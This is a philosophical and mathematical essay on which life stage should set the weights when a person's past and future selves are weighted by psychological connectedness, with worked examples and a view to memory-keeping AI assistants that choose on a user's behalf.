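# Which Stage of a Person Should Set the Weights When Their Past and Future Selves Are Weighted by Connectedness

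## The weighting rule and the stage it leaves unspecified

Connectedness weighting is a rule for making choices on behalf of one person over a long stretch of time. Someone at sixty may have forgotten most of what happened to them at twenty, dropped the ambitions they had then and adopted opinions that would have embarrassed their younger self. The rule divides such a life into stages, where a stage (some writers say "a self") is the person as they are during one short stretch. It weights each stage by how much psychology that stage shares with a chosen stage. The idea comes from the philosophy of personal identity, and it has recently become relevant in practice because software assistants that remember their users may serve one person through many such changes.

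Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants of this sort. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it at every step:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Here λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Unrolled, the formula gives weight λ(1 − λ)^k to the values the user held k steps before the latest observation, and no weight to values the user has yet to acquire. So an assistant that merely learns from its user already weights that user's stages, but the weights come from a learning rate rather than a view about which stages deserve to count. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the related questions of whether an AI companion should cater to what its user wants now or challenge those wants for the user's long-term benefit, and how to discount long-term against present well-being.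 Connectedness is one possible basis for the discount.

### Connectedness and continuity

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, starts with what he calls "direct" psychological relations, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or different expressions of a lasting character trait. Two stages of a person are connected when such relations hold between them. Connectedness has degrees because the relations can vary in number and strength. Two stages have continuity when a chain of these relations links them. A woman who can't remember a day in her childhood has no connection of memory to that day, but she has continuity of memory with it if on every day since, she remembered the day before.

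*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) defines these terms more exactly. Two stages are strongly connected when there are very many direct connections between them. Parfit suggests that this means at least half as many as hold over an ordinary day in nearly every actual life. Two stages are continuous when a chain of strongly connected stages links them. The first and last stages of such a chain are therefore continuous, even though they may not be strongly connected to each other.

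Only connectedness can supply graded weights, because continuity is better treated as something that either holds or doesn't. One way to give continuity degrees would be to grade a chain by its weakest link, but Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, objects with the case of St Paul, whose life contains one violent change on the road to Damascus. Someone else might drift through a dozen moderate changes and end up just as far from where she began. Grading by the weakest link makes her erratic life more continuous than Paul's, since none of her changes is as violent as his, and that seems wrong. Let c(a,s) be the connectedness between stages a and s, running from 0 to 1, with c(a,a) = 1.

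### Why concern might follow connectedness

Parfit (1982) argues in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that a person may rationally care less about the parts of their future to which they are now less closely connected. This contradicts the orthodox view of prudence, held by the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their future. Parfit's first premise is that a person's identity over time consists only in psychological and bodily relations, some of which weaken over the years. His second is that people can, without being irrational, give less weight to a relation they value where it is weaker. We already think this way about friendship and complicity.

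A defender of equal concern can answer that all of my future is equally mine. Parfit agrees but denies that this matters. All of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, in the sense that makes even the birds outside his window distant cousins, but nobody thinks he must leave as much to his cousins or the birds as to his children. Some relatives are closer than others, even though being a relative has no degrees. Similarly, being the same person has no degrees, but the relations that make up sameness over time do, and they hold between a person at one time and that person at another. If the defender tries to leave time out and talk only about the person as a whole, Parfit replies, "I can be concerned only at particular times."

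Two limits on this argument affect its use in an assistant. First, the discount is for weakening connections, not for time itself, so it may be zero over short periods. Parfit allows that a person may be as closely connected to himself in five years as to himself in five minutes, though not to himself in fifty years. Second, the argument shows only that people may care less about a distant stage, not that they must. Parfit leaves room for the reply that actual lives always contain enough connectedness to make equal concern reasonable.

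The second limit is more serious. Parfit imagines a young man who spends money that would have brought him greater benefits in old age, because he feels little connection to the old man he will become. On the revised view of prudence, he isn't irrational. Parfit thinks he is still open to criticism, and that perhaps we should begin to say he acts wrongly, much as if he had imposed the burden on somebody else. The permission covers a person's concern for his own future, so it doesn't justify an assistant that arranges the spending for him. The argument removes one objection to weighting by connectedness (that it is irrational) but doesn't make the positive case for it.

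Part of the case for weighting by connectedness comes from the defects of strict identity, under which an assistant would count every stage that is the same person as its user. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that connectedness, continuity or both matter in survival, and that identity doesn't. He also argues that in some imaginable cases the question whether a future person will be me has no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts about the connections. An assistant that used identity would have to settle that question before it could count a stage, while one that used connectedness could work directly from the facts.

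Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses R. M. Hare's example of a classics graduate who is about to start a doctorate when he is unexpectedly offered a job as an engine-driver, the job he wanted as a small boy. The boy and the graduate are the same person, so identity gives no reason to count the boy's ambition less. Connectedness does give a reason, and it can reduce the ambition's weight without setting it to zero. Pettigrew also holds that equal weights can alienate people from their own decisions, because a choice may then reflect mostly values they don't now have. He concludes that rationality doesn't require equal weights, but he doesn't say that it forbids them.

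### The formula and its free parameter

With x for an option, the rule is

V_a(x) = Σ_s c(a,s) · u_s(x)

The sum runs over all the stages s of the person's life. Each term is the value u_s(x) that the option has for that stage, multiplied by the stage's connectedness to a. The assistant picks the option with the highest total. Pettigrew's formula has the same form, except that his weights sum to 1 and he includes probabilities for uncertain outcomes. Making the weights sum to 1 doesn't change the ranking as long as the options don't affect the weights, because it divides every total by the same number.

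Connectedness is a relation between two stages, but the sum ranges over only one of them. The formula does not specify the other, the reference stage a. Pettigrew describes the weights as "parameters that have yet to be fixed" and then recommends setting them by connectedness to the present self. Using the present self as the reference stage is a further premise, which is natural when people decide for themselves because they deliberate in the present. Parfit also assumes this throughout his early work, where he suggests that we could use "I" for only the part of our lives to which we are most strongly connected when speaking.

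An assistant that weighs the stages of a user's life is not itself one of those stages. It may have a detailed record of the user at thirty and a fair forecast of the user at seventy, and it could measure connectedness from either as easily as from the user giving instructions today. Using the present stage as the reference therefore needs a reason other than the fact that deliberation happens in the present.

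The term u_s(x) also has two readings. It can stand for the goods of a stage, meaning the welfare the stage has while it exists. Or it can stand for the stage's verdict, meaning how the person ranks the options, including those whose effects fall at other times, by the values they hold at that stage.

Pettigrew's example of Fernando shows how the two readings differ. Fernando can sign a binding agreement under which his pension scheme will give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He favours this now, but expects that after retiring he will want the money to go to his children. If u_s measures goods, the young Fernando's approval of the donation adds nothing to the total, because the money moves decades after his stage is over. If u_s measures verdicts, his approval counts, and it gets full weight when the young stage is the reference. The readings also treat the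 past differently. Past goods are the same whatever anyone now chooses, so they drop out of every comparison, whereas the verdicts of past stages may favour one option over another and can change which ranks higher. Using verdicts raises its own difficulty, because adding them up requires a common scale for the strength of one person's preferences at different ages.

The rule's plausibility may depend on whether it discounts a later self's goods or its verdicts. Steuwer asks us to imagine learning that we will develop Alzheimer's disease and that the later person, continuous with us but only weakly connected, will be tortured. He sees no reason to be less horrified than if we were to keep our memories. He thinks Parfit confuses our wish to avoid such changes with the basis of our concern for ourselves once they have happened. Similarly, parents want their children to be happy and successful,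 but don't love them less if they turn out otherwise. This is a strong objection to discounting goods. It is hard to believe that an assistant should arrange less pain relief for an old woman because she has forgotten her youth. The objection has much less force against discounting verdicts, since one can care fully about how the old woman fares and still doubt that her opinions should govern choices about her life at thirty.

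### Four stages and two options

Suppose a life has four stages, one period apart. Connectedness depends only on the distance between stages and is 1 at distance 0, 0.65 at distance 1, 0.445 at distance 2 and 0.3185 at distance 3. These figures follow from a simple model Ahmed uses, in which memories fade and character traits last longer. A period is best thought of as a decade or more, given what Parfit allows about five years.

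The assistant must choose between 70 units of welfare for stage 3 and 100 units for stage 4. Here u_s denotes goods, so stages 1 and 2 get nothing either way.

| Reference stage | Sooner option: 70 at stage 3 | Later option: 100 at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 70 × 0.445 = 31.15 | 100 × 0.3185 = 31.85 |
| Stage 2 | 70 × 0.65 = 45.5 | 100 × 0.445 = 44.5 |

The later option wins narrowly when weighted from stage 1, but the sooner option does when weighted from stage 2. Moving the reference stage forward by one period brings both beneficiaries closer and raises both weights, but the weight of stage 3 rises by about 46 per cent and that of stage 4 by only about 40 per cent, which is enough to reverse the order. Only the reference stage differs between the two rows of the table; the options, the person, the welfare on offer and the connectedness between any two stages are the same.

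The pattern resembles an older one in Parfit's *Rationality and Time*, which draws two curves for how much someone cares, month by month, about a lesser reward due in May and a greater one due in June. In March the person prefers the greater reward, but by the end of April the curves have crossed and they prefer the lesser. Parfit's character Proximus cares about nearness itself, so a critic can accuse him of giving weight to a mere date. A critic of the four-stage example needs a different objection, because dates have no weight there. But if the present always serves as the reference, the preference still reverses, and at stage 2 the person drops the plan they made at stage 1, which in some circumstances leaves them worse off.

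### Candidates for the reference stage

The most familiar candidate is the present stage, so the stage that sets the weights changes as the person ages. Alternatively, an earlier stage could keep setting them. Parfit describes a nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals who signs away the estates he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, even if he asks her to. He wants her to regard the man who asks as only his later self.

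A third possibility is the stage that lives with the outcome, because it bears the consequences. In the four-stage example, however, that stage differs between the two options. Measured from stage 3, the sooner option wins by 70 to 65, and measured from stage 4, the later option wins by 100 to 45.5. The last stage of the life also has some claim, because it alone has the whole life behind it. One could also calculate V_a from every stage and take an average, which avoids picking a single stage but requires deciding how much each should contribute. Or there may be no reference stage. If every c is 1, as Sidgwick's equal concern implies, 100 units beat 70 whichever stage is present.

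## When two reference stages agree about the future

Some patterns of unequal weights make the choice of reference stage as harmless as equal weights do. If people's connectedness to their own futures followed one of these patterns, an assistant could weight the stages of a user's life by connectedness without having to decide whose connectedness to use. The question of which patterns qualify has a complete mathematical answer, at least when u_s stands for goods and the stages in question still lie ahead. Past stages, whose verdicts may also count, are a separate source of disagreement. Whether a human life follows such a pattern depends on how memories and character traits fade.

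### Proportional weights

Computer scientists face a version of this problem when they design agents that add up rewards over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider an agent that may discount the future differently at different ages. At age k it gives a reward at time t the weight d(k,t), and it picks the plan with the largest weighted sum of rewards from then on. The weights it uses at one age form its discount vector at that age. The agent is time consistent if, in every environment it could face and every situation it could reach, it picks the same action it would have picked for that situation at an earlier age.

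Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time consistent exactly when each later discount vector is a constant multiple of the first over the times that remain:

d(k,t) = α_k · d(1,t) for every t ≥ k

The constant α_k may change from one age to the next, but at any one age it must be the same for all reward times.

Proportional weights are enough because halving every weight, for example, halves the total for every plan, so the best plan stays the best. To show that the weights must be proportional, the proof uses an environment with a single choice, between a reward at one time and a different reward at a later time. The rewards are chosen so that the agent is indifferent under its first discount vector. If a later vector weighted the two times in a different ratio, the agent would no longer be indifferent, and slightly adjusting one reward would make it choose one way early on and the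 other way later. So the ratio has to stay the same. Repeating the argument for each neighbouring pair of times fixes all the ratios, which makes the later vector a constant multiple of the first.

In the four-stage life, 100 units at stage 4 are worth the same as 71.6 units at stage 3 if weighted from stage 1 (0.3185 divided by 0.445), but 68.5 units if weighted from stage 2 (0.445 divided by 0.65). The sooner option in the example produced a reversal because its 70 units lie between these two figures. Any other sooner reward in that range would also have produced one, and any reward outside it would not. Two reference stages whose weights are not proportional can therefore still agree about most choices. They agree when one option is much better than the other, and they agree trivially when only one stage stands to gain.

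### The multiplication condition

The theorem takes a simpler form for connectedness, because every stage has connectedness 1 to itself. Let a be an earlier reference stage and b a later one. They agree about every possible choice affecting only b and the stages after it if and only if there is some constant α such that c(a,s) = α · c(b,s) for every s from b onward. Putting s = b gives c(a,b) = α · c(b,b) = α. The constant can therefore only be the connectedness between the two reference stages themselves, and the condition becomes

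c(a,s) = c(a,b) · c(b,s)

whenever a comes before b and b before s.

The four-stage life fails this test. Connectedness is 0.65 over one period and 0.445 over two, but 0.65 × 0.65 is only 0.4225. Over three periods it is 0.3185, while 0.65 × 0.445 is about 0.289. Stage 1 is therefore more closely connected to stages 3 and 4 than we would predict by multiplying its connectedness to stage 2 by stage 2's connectedness to them.

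These failures are small, and a second theorem by Lattimore and Hutter limits the damage they can do. Suppose an agent re-weights at every step. Its regret is how much worse it does, judged by its first discount vector, than if it had kept to its first plan. The theorem bounds this regret by adding up the differences between successive discount vectors. Multiplying a vector by a constant changes no choices, so we can first rescale the weights from stages 2, 3 and 4 to bring them close to stage 1's. For goods of at most 100 units per stage, the bound is then about 6.6 units as weighted from stage 1. In the choice between 70 and 100 units, the actual regret is only 0.7.

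Weights that are far from proportional can lead to much worse outcomes. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits. At each step it plans to collect on the next one, but when that step arrives it makes the same plan again, so it never collects the reward.

### Links that fade at different rates

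Ahmed has a model that explains why lives with the multiplicative pattern would be rather special. In it, each psychological link between a stage and its future has a constant chance of breaking in any short interval, provided it has lasted until then. Different kinds of links may have different chances. In his illustration, half of a person's links are memories, of which 50 per cent fade each day, and half are character traits, of which 20 per cent fade each day. Ahmed admits that these rates are unrealistically fast, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

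| Periods ahead | Surviving memories | Surviving traits | Connectedness | Share of previous connectedness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.256 | 0.3185 | 0.72 |

The last column rises because the fragile links disappear first. Traits make up half of the links at the start, about 62 per cent of the survivors after one period and about 80 per cent after three. As the surviving links become more durable on average, each further period destroys a smaller proportion of them. In the table, 0.68 and 0.72 are Ahmed's discount values for a one-period delay that begins one and two periods ahead, respectively. Each is the amount of well-being at the start of the delay that the person would accept in place of one unit at the end. These are the same two exchange rates, 68.5 and 71.6 units for 100,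 that the 70 units fell between.

Ahmed compares this to a lump of material containing equal numbers of polonium-212 atoms, which decay very quickly, and uranium-235 atoms, which decay very slowly. The lump loses its original atoms quickly at first, but once most of the polonium has decayed, nearly all the original atoms left are uranium, and the losses slow down.

Unlike the lump, which gets no fresh polonium, a person keeps forming new memories, most of which won't last. If stage 2 has the same mixture of links to its own future as stage 1 had to its own, it has a full supply of fragile links, and the part of its psychology that comes from stage 1 is more durable than the rest. So 65 per cent of all stage 2's links survive the next period, but 68 per cent of those it inherited from stage 1 do. The multiplication condition would hold only if the inherited part were exactly as durable as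 the whole.

When every stage uses the same mixture, the size of the failure measures how unequal the fading rates are. The gap between 0.445 and 0.4225 is 0.0225, which is the variance of the two survival rates, because 0.5 and 0.8 each lie 0.15 from their average and 0.15 squared is 0.0225. The gap disappears if every link fades at the same rate. Ahmed proves that if a person gives some weight to links with at least two different decay rates, a delay of a given length reduces the weight by a smaller proportion the further off the delay is. His proof compares the rates in pairs, and every pair with unequal rates shifts the result in the same direction, so no choice of positive weights can cancel the effect.

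The point doesn't require precise figures. Pettigrew also makes it with a memory of scratching his nose two minutes ago, which will soon be gone, and a friend's message about when her baby is due, which he may remember for years. He is much less connected to his self an hour from now than to his self a minute from now. But he is almost equally connected to his self a year and a minute from now and his self a year and an hour from now, because all the fleeting memories will be gone by then.

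One objection is that hardly anybody thinks about their future this way. People don't know how fast their memories and traits fade, and someone who estimates that her links as a whole fade at a steady rate would use weights that do multiply. Ahmed replies that Parfit's argument is about what a person has reason to do, so it should apply equally to somebody who does know the rates. He adds that a person only needs to know that some kinds of link generally outlast others, which almost everyone knows. The objection is even weaker for an assistant, since one with a long record of its user could see that her tastes in people have lasted for decades while her memories of ordinary afternoons have not, and would have no good reason to treat them as equally durable.

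The objection has some force where a person expects a sudden upheaval, since the model assumes that each link is as likely to break in one short interval as in another. Ahmed accepts that his formula would be wrong over such a period, but he thinks Parfit's argument should at least hold when life goes on roughly as normal. Even an upheaval may not change the disagreement. If some event between stages 3 and 4 halves all links across it, whichever stage they come from, then c(1,4) and c(2,4) both fall by half, and the two sides of the multiplication condition stay as unequal as before.

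### Adding continuity

Parfit named continuity as well as connectedness among the relations that matter, and one might hope that continuity would steady the weights because it doesn't fade. Ahmed considers giving it a fixed share λ of a person's concern for a later stage, so that the weight becomes

(1 − λ) · connectedness + λ · continuity

where continuity is 1 if it holds and 0 if not. He gives a reason why someone might want this. A future person could have many direct links to Alice, his representative chooser, without being continuous with her, and it may matter to Alice whether the person who gets a benefit is really her.

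Adding continuity makes the failure worse. Continuity always holds within one life, so the extra term acts like a link that never breaks, which widens the spread of decay rates. With λ at 0.2, the weights for one and two periods ahead become 0.72 and 0.556. The square of 0.72 is about 0.518, so the gap grows from 0.0225 to about 0.038. Even a person whose memories and traits all faded at one rate would now fail the condition, because her continuity would not fade. The problem goes away only at λ = 1, where every stage of the life has equal weight and connectedness plays no part.

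Continuity could also be a precondition for counting a stage at all, but since the precondition holds throughout the person's life, the weights would just be those of connectedness. Or the person could weight each later stage by how confident she is that she will still be continuous with it. Ahmed thinks that this kind of weighting plausibly discounts a given delay by the same amount however far off it is. The discount is then the probability that continuity breaks during the delay, which depends on how long the delay lasts. But these weights discount for the risk of not being there, whereas Parfit wanted to explain why a person might care less about a distant stage that she is certain to reach. Her confidence that she will be continuous with such a stage is 1, so the discount is zero.

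### Delay consistency, time consistency and stationarity

Ahmed's conclusion is about delays as seen from one stage, while the multiplication condition compares two reference stages. We need to distinguish three properties to get from one to the other. Suppose a person at stage a compares benefits at two later stages, s and s + d.

Delay consistency requires the ratio c(a,s+d)/c(a,s) to be the same for every s, so the discount for waiting depends only on how long the wait is.

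Time consistency requires c(a,s+d)/c(a,s) to equal c(b,s+d)/c(b,s) for every b between a and s. This is the multiplication condition in another form, as we can see by setting s = b.

Stationarity requires c(a,a+d) to be the same for every a, so that the future looks alike from every present.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses "stationarity" to mean delay consistency, as is common in economics, and uses "invariance" for what this report calls stationarity.

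Any two of the properties imply the third, a result that paper credits to Halevy (2015). We can picture the reference stage and the two beneficiaries as three markers on a line. Under delay consistency, the beneficiaries' relative weight stays the same when we move both of them by the same amount, and under stationarity it stays the same when we move all three markers by the same amount. If we move all three forward a year and then move the beneficiaries back a year, only the reference stage ends up in a new place, so delay consistency and stationarity together imply time consistency. The other two combinations work similarly.

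Any one of them can hold alone, however.

| Weight of stage s from stage a | Delay consistency | Time consistency | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's fading memories and traits, same mixture at every stage | No | No | Yes |
| A constant proportion lost per period, but a different proportion from each reference stage | Yes | No | No |
| (1 + a)/(1 + s) | No | Yes | No |
| 0.65 to the power of (s − a) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

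The bottom row shows exponential weights, which fall by the same proportion in every period and at the same rate from every reference stage. The economist R. H. Strotz showed in 1955 that these are the only weights with all three properties. The proof uses the multiplication condition. Stationarity means that connectedness depends only on the distance d between stages, so we can write it as f(d). The condition becomes f(d + e) = f(d) · f(e), so f(2) is f(1) squared, f(3) is f(1) cubed, and so on. If f(1) is 0.65, the weights must be 0.65, 0.4225, 0.275. Equal weights are the special case where f(1) is 1.

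Strotz's result changed how economists regarded exponential discounting. Paul Samuelson had introduced it in the 1930s for simplicity and disclaimed any ethical meaning, but within a few decades many economists took it to be the only rational way to discount. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out a gap in this reasoning. Many people would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. These preferences violate delay consistency, but a person holds both at the same time, so she hasn't reversed either one. If she is still willing to wait when the year is up, she has kept to her plan. To predict a reversal, we also have to assume stationarity, meaning that in a year she will feel about an immediate $100 as she does today.

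Experiments suggest that this assumption is often false. Few studies have called people back to choose a second time. In those that have, according to the same paper, a substantial number of participants violated stationarity, and many of those who changed their preferences had not violated delay consistency in the first place. The paper cites Halevy again and Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017). These findings concern preferences between rewards, which may reflect uncertainty or habit as much as connectedness, so they don't reveal the shape of c. But they do bear on how to measure it. If a woman of thirty rates how connected she feels to herself at forty and at fifty, her answers give c(30,40) and c(30,50). The multiplication condition also involves c(40,50), which we can't infer from her ratings unless we assume stationarity. An assistant with records of her at thirty and at forty would be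 better placed to estimate it.

### Weights that change with age

Without stationarity, reference stages can also agree on weights that are not exponential. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the first stage can assign any positive weights, and the weights are time-consistent exactly when each later stage keeps the same proportions among the stages that remain.

In the four-stage life, the recipe keeps the weights from stage 1 at 1, 0.65, 0.445 and 0.3185. Stage 2's connectedness to stage 3 then has to be 0.445/0.65, or 0.685, and stage 3's connectedness to stage 4 has to be 0.3185/0.445, or 0.716. So the person would have to grow more connected to their next stage as they aged. This isn't absurd. Lattimore and Hutter mention that humans become less short-sighted as they grow older, and give this as a reason for letting an agent's discounting depend on its age.

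Ahmed gives an example of such weights. At date t, his Alice values a delay from T1 to T2 days ahead by the formula

V_t(T1,T2) = (1 + t + T1)/(1 + t + T2)

On day 0, delaying a benefit from day 1 to day 2 reduces its value to Alice by a third, while delaying it from day 8 to day 9 reduces it by only a tenth. On day 7, the delay from day 8 to day 9 starts tomorrow, so if Alice hadn't changed, it would now reduce the value by a third. But the formula also depends on the current date, and at t = 7 the benefit still keeps 9/10 of its value. Alice has become more patient at exactly the rate needed to offset the approach of the benefit. Date s has weight (1 + a)/(1 + s) as seen from date a, and these weights multiply as the condition requires, because (1 + a)/(1 + b) times (1 + b)/(1 + s) is (1 + a)/(1 + s).

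Ahmed accepts that this Alice would escape exploitation, but he doesn't think the formula can help Parfit. He asks why rationality should require Alice to care less about her consumption nine days ahead on 1 January 2016 than on 1 June 2017, just because her past is shorter on the earlier date. The formula also leaves out connectedness and continuity. Even if Alice were equally connected to herself nine days ahead on both dates, she would still have to be more patient on the later one. Adopting the formula therefore means giving up Parfit's reason for discounting.

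I think Ahmed is right about this particular formula, but his argument fails as a defence of stationarity in general. Pettigrew points out that connectedness can change from one date to another. Suppose that 1 March is an ordinary day for Alice and that on 1 September she starts a new job, or her first child is born, or her country passes a law she has campaigned for all her life. Most of what she experiences on 1 March fades by the next morning, but her experience of 1 September stays with her, so her connectedness to the following day is stronger in September than in March. Her weights then violate stationarity for an entirely Parfitian reason that doesn't depend on the dates themselves.

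This answers Ahmed's claim that rationality requires stationarity. It doesn't make reference stages agree, and Pettigrew doesn't think it does. He notes that Alice might have a long run of very similar days. Over such a run her weights would satisfy stationarity, and because her links fade at different rates, they would violate delay consistency and therefore time consistency. He concludes that some Parfitian weights leave a person exploitable, but denies that this makes them irrational.

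Eventful periods may not help the two stages agree, even when they occur. In the earlier model, every link is either fragile, with half surviving each period, or durable, with four-fifths surviving. Suppose Alice's lasting memories are durable links. Stage 2 then agrees with stage 1 about stages 3 and 4 only if about 62 per cent of stage 2's links are durable, the same share as among the links it inherited from stage 1. Only half of an ordinary stage 2's links are durable, so it treats 100 units at stage 4 as worth 68.5 units at stage 3, while stage 1 treats them as worth 71.6.

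Now suppose that stage 2 is so eventful that 80 per cent of its links are durable. Its connectedness to stage 3 rises to 0.74 and to stage 4 to 0.562, and its exchange rate becomes 75.9. The two stages still disagree, but in the opposite direction. Offered 74 units at stage 3 or 100 at stage 4, the person would choose the sooner option using stage 1's weights (32.9 against 31.9) and the later option using stage 2's (56.2 against 54.8). A memorable decade can therefore make someone more patient than their younger self planned for, which would also overturn the plan. The stages agree only if the links the person gains between them are exactly as lasting as the ones they have kept, and there is no reason to expect that.

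## Why counting past stages makes reference stages disagree

If all of a person's psychological links faded at the same steady rate, any two of their stages would agree about every choice that affects only the stages still to come. They would still disagree about the life as a whole, because each stage counts itself fully and the other less. No pattern of fading can remove this disagreement.

### Proportional weights over a whole life

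Let a be the earlier stage and b the later one, and suppose they rank every option alike, including options that differ in what they do for stages before b. The argument for proportional weights works as it did for the future, but the weights now have to be proportional over the whole life:

c(a,s) = α · c(b,s) for every s

Putting s = b gives α = c(a,b), as before. But the earlier stage now falls within the range too, and putting s = a gives 1 = α · c(b,a). Together these imply

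c(a,b) · c(b,a) = 1

Connectedness is never more than 1, so the product can equal 1 only if both factors do. The two stages must therefore be fully connected to each other. α is then 1, so they must also have the same connectedness to every other stage. Every pair of stages in a life agrees only if every c is 1, which is Sidgwick's equal concern.

The result doesn't assume that connectedness is the same in both directions. An old man may remember the boy he was, while the boy had only vague intentions for the old man. If either connection is less than complete, the product of the two is below 1, and the boy and the old man will disagree about some choice.

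The disagreement can be large. In Ahmed's model, connectedness over one period is 0.65. If it fades backwards as it does forwards, 100 units at stage 2 are worth 65 units at stage 1 when weighted from stage 1, and 154 when weighted from stage 2. So the two stages disagree whenever the choice is between 100 units for stage 2 and an amount between 65 and 154 units for stage 1. When both beneficiaries were in the future, the range was only 68.5 to 71.6.

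The proof assumes that the interests of different stages can vary independently, so that for any combination of gains and losses across the stages, there are two options that differ by exactly that combination. If everything that benefited one stage also benefited the other in a fixed proportion, they would agree whatever their weights. The assumption is easy to accept for goods, since money spent at thirty is no longer there at sixty-five. It is less realistic for the verdicts of neighbouring stages, because people keep most of their values from one year to the next. The result therefore shows that any two imperfectly connected stages would disagree about some possible choices, but not how often such choices come up.

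### Past goods and regret

*The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy 2000) derives a version of this condition for consumption. In its two-period case, a person in the first period gives full weight to first-period consumption and weight β to second-period consumption. In the second period, they give full weight to second-period consumption and weight δ to first-period consumption. Their tastes stay the same only if δ = 1/β, which is the two-sided condition with β in place of c(a,b) and δ in place of c(b,a).

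They allow δ to be greater than 1, so the condition can hold in their model, but only for a very strange person. If β is 0.9 a year, a woman of thirty would have to care roughly 17 times as much about an apple she ate when she was three as about an apple she could eat today. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, also notices that someone who discounts the future exponentially, and extends the same curve into the past, cares more about the past the more distant it is.

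Caplin and Leahy think people discount the past instead. Most of us would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it this evening. We also forget, and it is hard to see why a meal from ten years ago should still matter to someone who can't remember it.

Only the point about forgetting supports weighting by connectedness. The preference for having unpleasant things behind us seems to have a different source. In a case of Parfit's that Callender discusses, a hospital patient who has taken an amnesia pill doesn't know whether he had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter one tomorrow. Many people in his place would hope for the long one yesterday. Apart from the missing memory, he is about as closely connected to yesterday's stage as to tomorrow's, so connectedness can't explain most of this preference. The two-sided result doesn't require an explanation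 of the preference, only that the past never counts for more than the present.

Discounting the past needn't make anyone abandon a plan. If a person discounts exponentially in both directions from the present, the relative weights of any two future dates never change, so the person is time consistent. (Callender denies that such weights are time consistent, but he applies the term to the past as well.) The person does come to disagree with earlier decisions, but can't change past consumption, so the disagreement shows up as regret. Caplin and Leahy call this "retrospective time inconsistency". Callender mentions exceptions where the past still affects choices. For example, someone who discounts the past may accept less for a service they have already provided than for one they have yet to provide.

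Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, calculate how large the regret could be. They model a man who knows in advance that he will start work at 25, retire at 65 and die at 80. He earns 1 unit a year while he works and receives 0.4 a year afterwards, and his savings earn 1 per cent interest. He discounts both the future and the past at 2 per cent a year. He makes a plan at 25 and sticks to it, but at 65 he wishes he had saved about three times as much.

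With these preferences, the man divides his lifetime resources among the years in proportion to their weights. His fifteen years of retirement have about 17 per cent of the total weight when judged from age 25, and about 32 per cent when judged from age 65. His retirement income covers 10 per cent either way, so his savings have to provide about 7 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. The share for retirement less than doubles, but savings triple because they only cover what his retirement income doesn't.

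The size of the regret depends on how he treats the past. If he doesn't discount it at all, he still wishes at 65 that he had saved about twice as much. If he gives it no weight, he wishes he had consumed nothing before retirement. The regret disappears only in the exceptional case where the weight of a past year grows by 2 per cent with every year that passes. At 65 he would then care more than twice as much about a year of consumption at 25 as about the current year. The figures also depend on the model. In the later published version, Caliendo and Findley (2020) find that a 66-year-old at retirement would think it best to have saved almost twice as much as he did. They also find that the regret is greater when people can choose when to retire, because, according to the 2016 draft, they then wish they had saved enough to stop work earlier.

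Disagreement about goods makes a practical difference. At 65 the man can only regret how little he saved, but at 25 his whole working life lay ahead of him, and he could have predicted what he would think at 65. An assistant managing his money at 25 would have to choose between two savings plans, and the one based on his weights at 65 would save three times as much by retirement. He never abandons his plan, but that doesn't settle which plan the assistant should have adopted.

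Economists usually measure a person's welfare by the first stage's ranking. Caplin and Leahy call this "the dictatorship of the present" and object that it ignores stages whose complaints are perfectly predictable. The published version, *The social discount rate* (2004), adds that private choices define the most short-sighted Pareto optimum. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better by one stage's ranking without being worse by another's. Many plans between the 25-year-old's and the 65-year-old's pass this test, and the one people follow leaves the least for later. Caplin and Leahy prefer a compromise that gives weight to every stage's ranking.

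### Past verdicts and changed choices

With verdicts, disagreement about the past can change what a person does next, because a later choice may still give a past stage what it wanted. Pettigrew quotes Parfit, who says he most wanted to be a poet when he was young. Parfit has since lost that desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. Pettigrew's own example, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band and express emotions through music. She has recently lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a new band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

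Parfit adds that his desire to be a poet wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. It therefore remains unfulfilled if he never writes another poem, even if he has stopped wanting to be a poet. Many desires are conditional in this way. If I want to go swimming tomorrow provided I still feel like it, and tomorrow I don't, staying at home doesn't frustrate my desire. An assistant that counts past verdicts would need to know whether the desire behind each one was conditional.

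Suppose a woman inherits a farm, and her assistant can keep it (X) or sell it (Y). At stage 1 she loves the farm and rates X 10 and Y 0. At stage 2 she is nearly indifferent and rates them 6 and 5. At stage 3 she wants to sell and rates them 0 and 10. The assistant correctly predicts these ratings from the start. Connectedness halves with each stage of distance in either direction.

| Reference stage | Keep (X) | Sell (Y) | Keep, without past verdicts | Sell, without past verdicts |
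|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10 + 3 + 0 = 13 | 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Stage 2 | 5 + 6 + 0 = 11 | 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Stage 3 | 2.5 + 3 + 0 = 5.5 | 0 + 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 | 0 | 10 |

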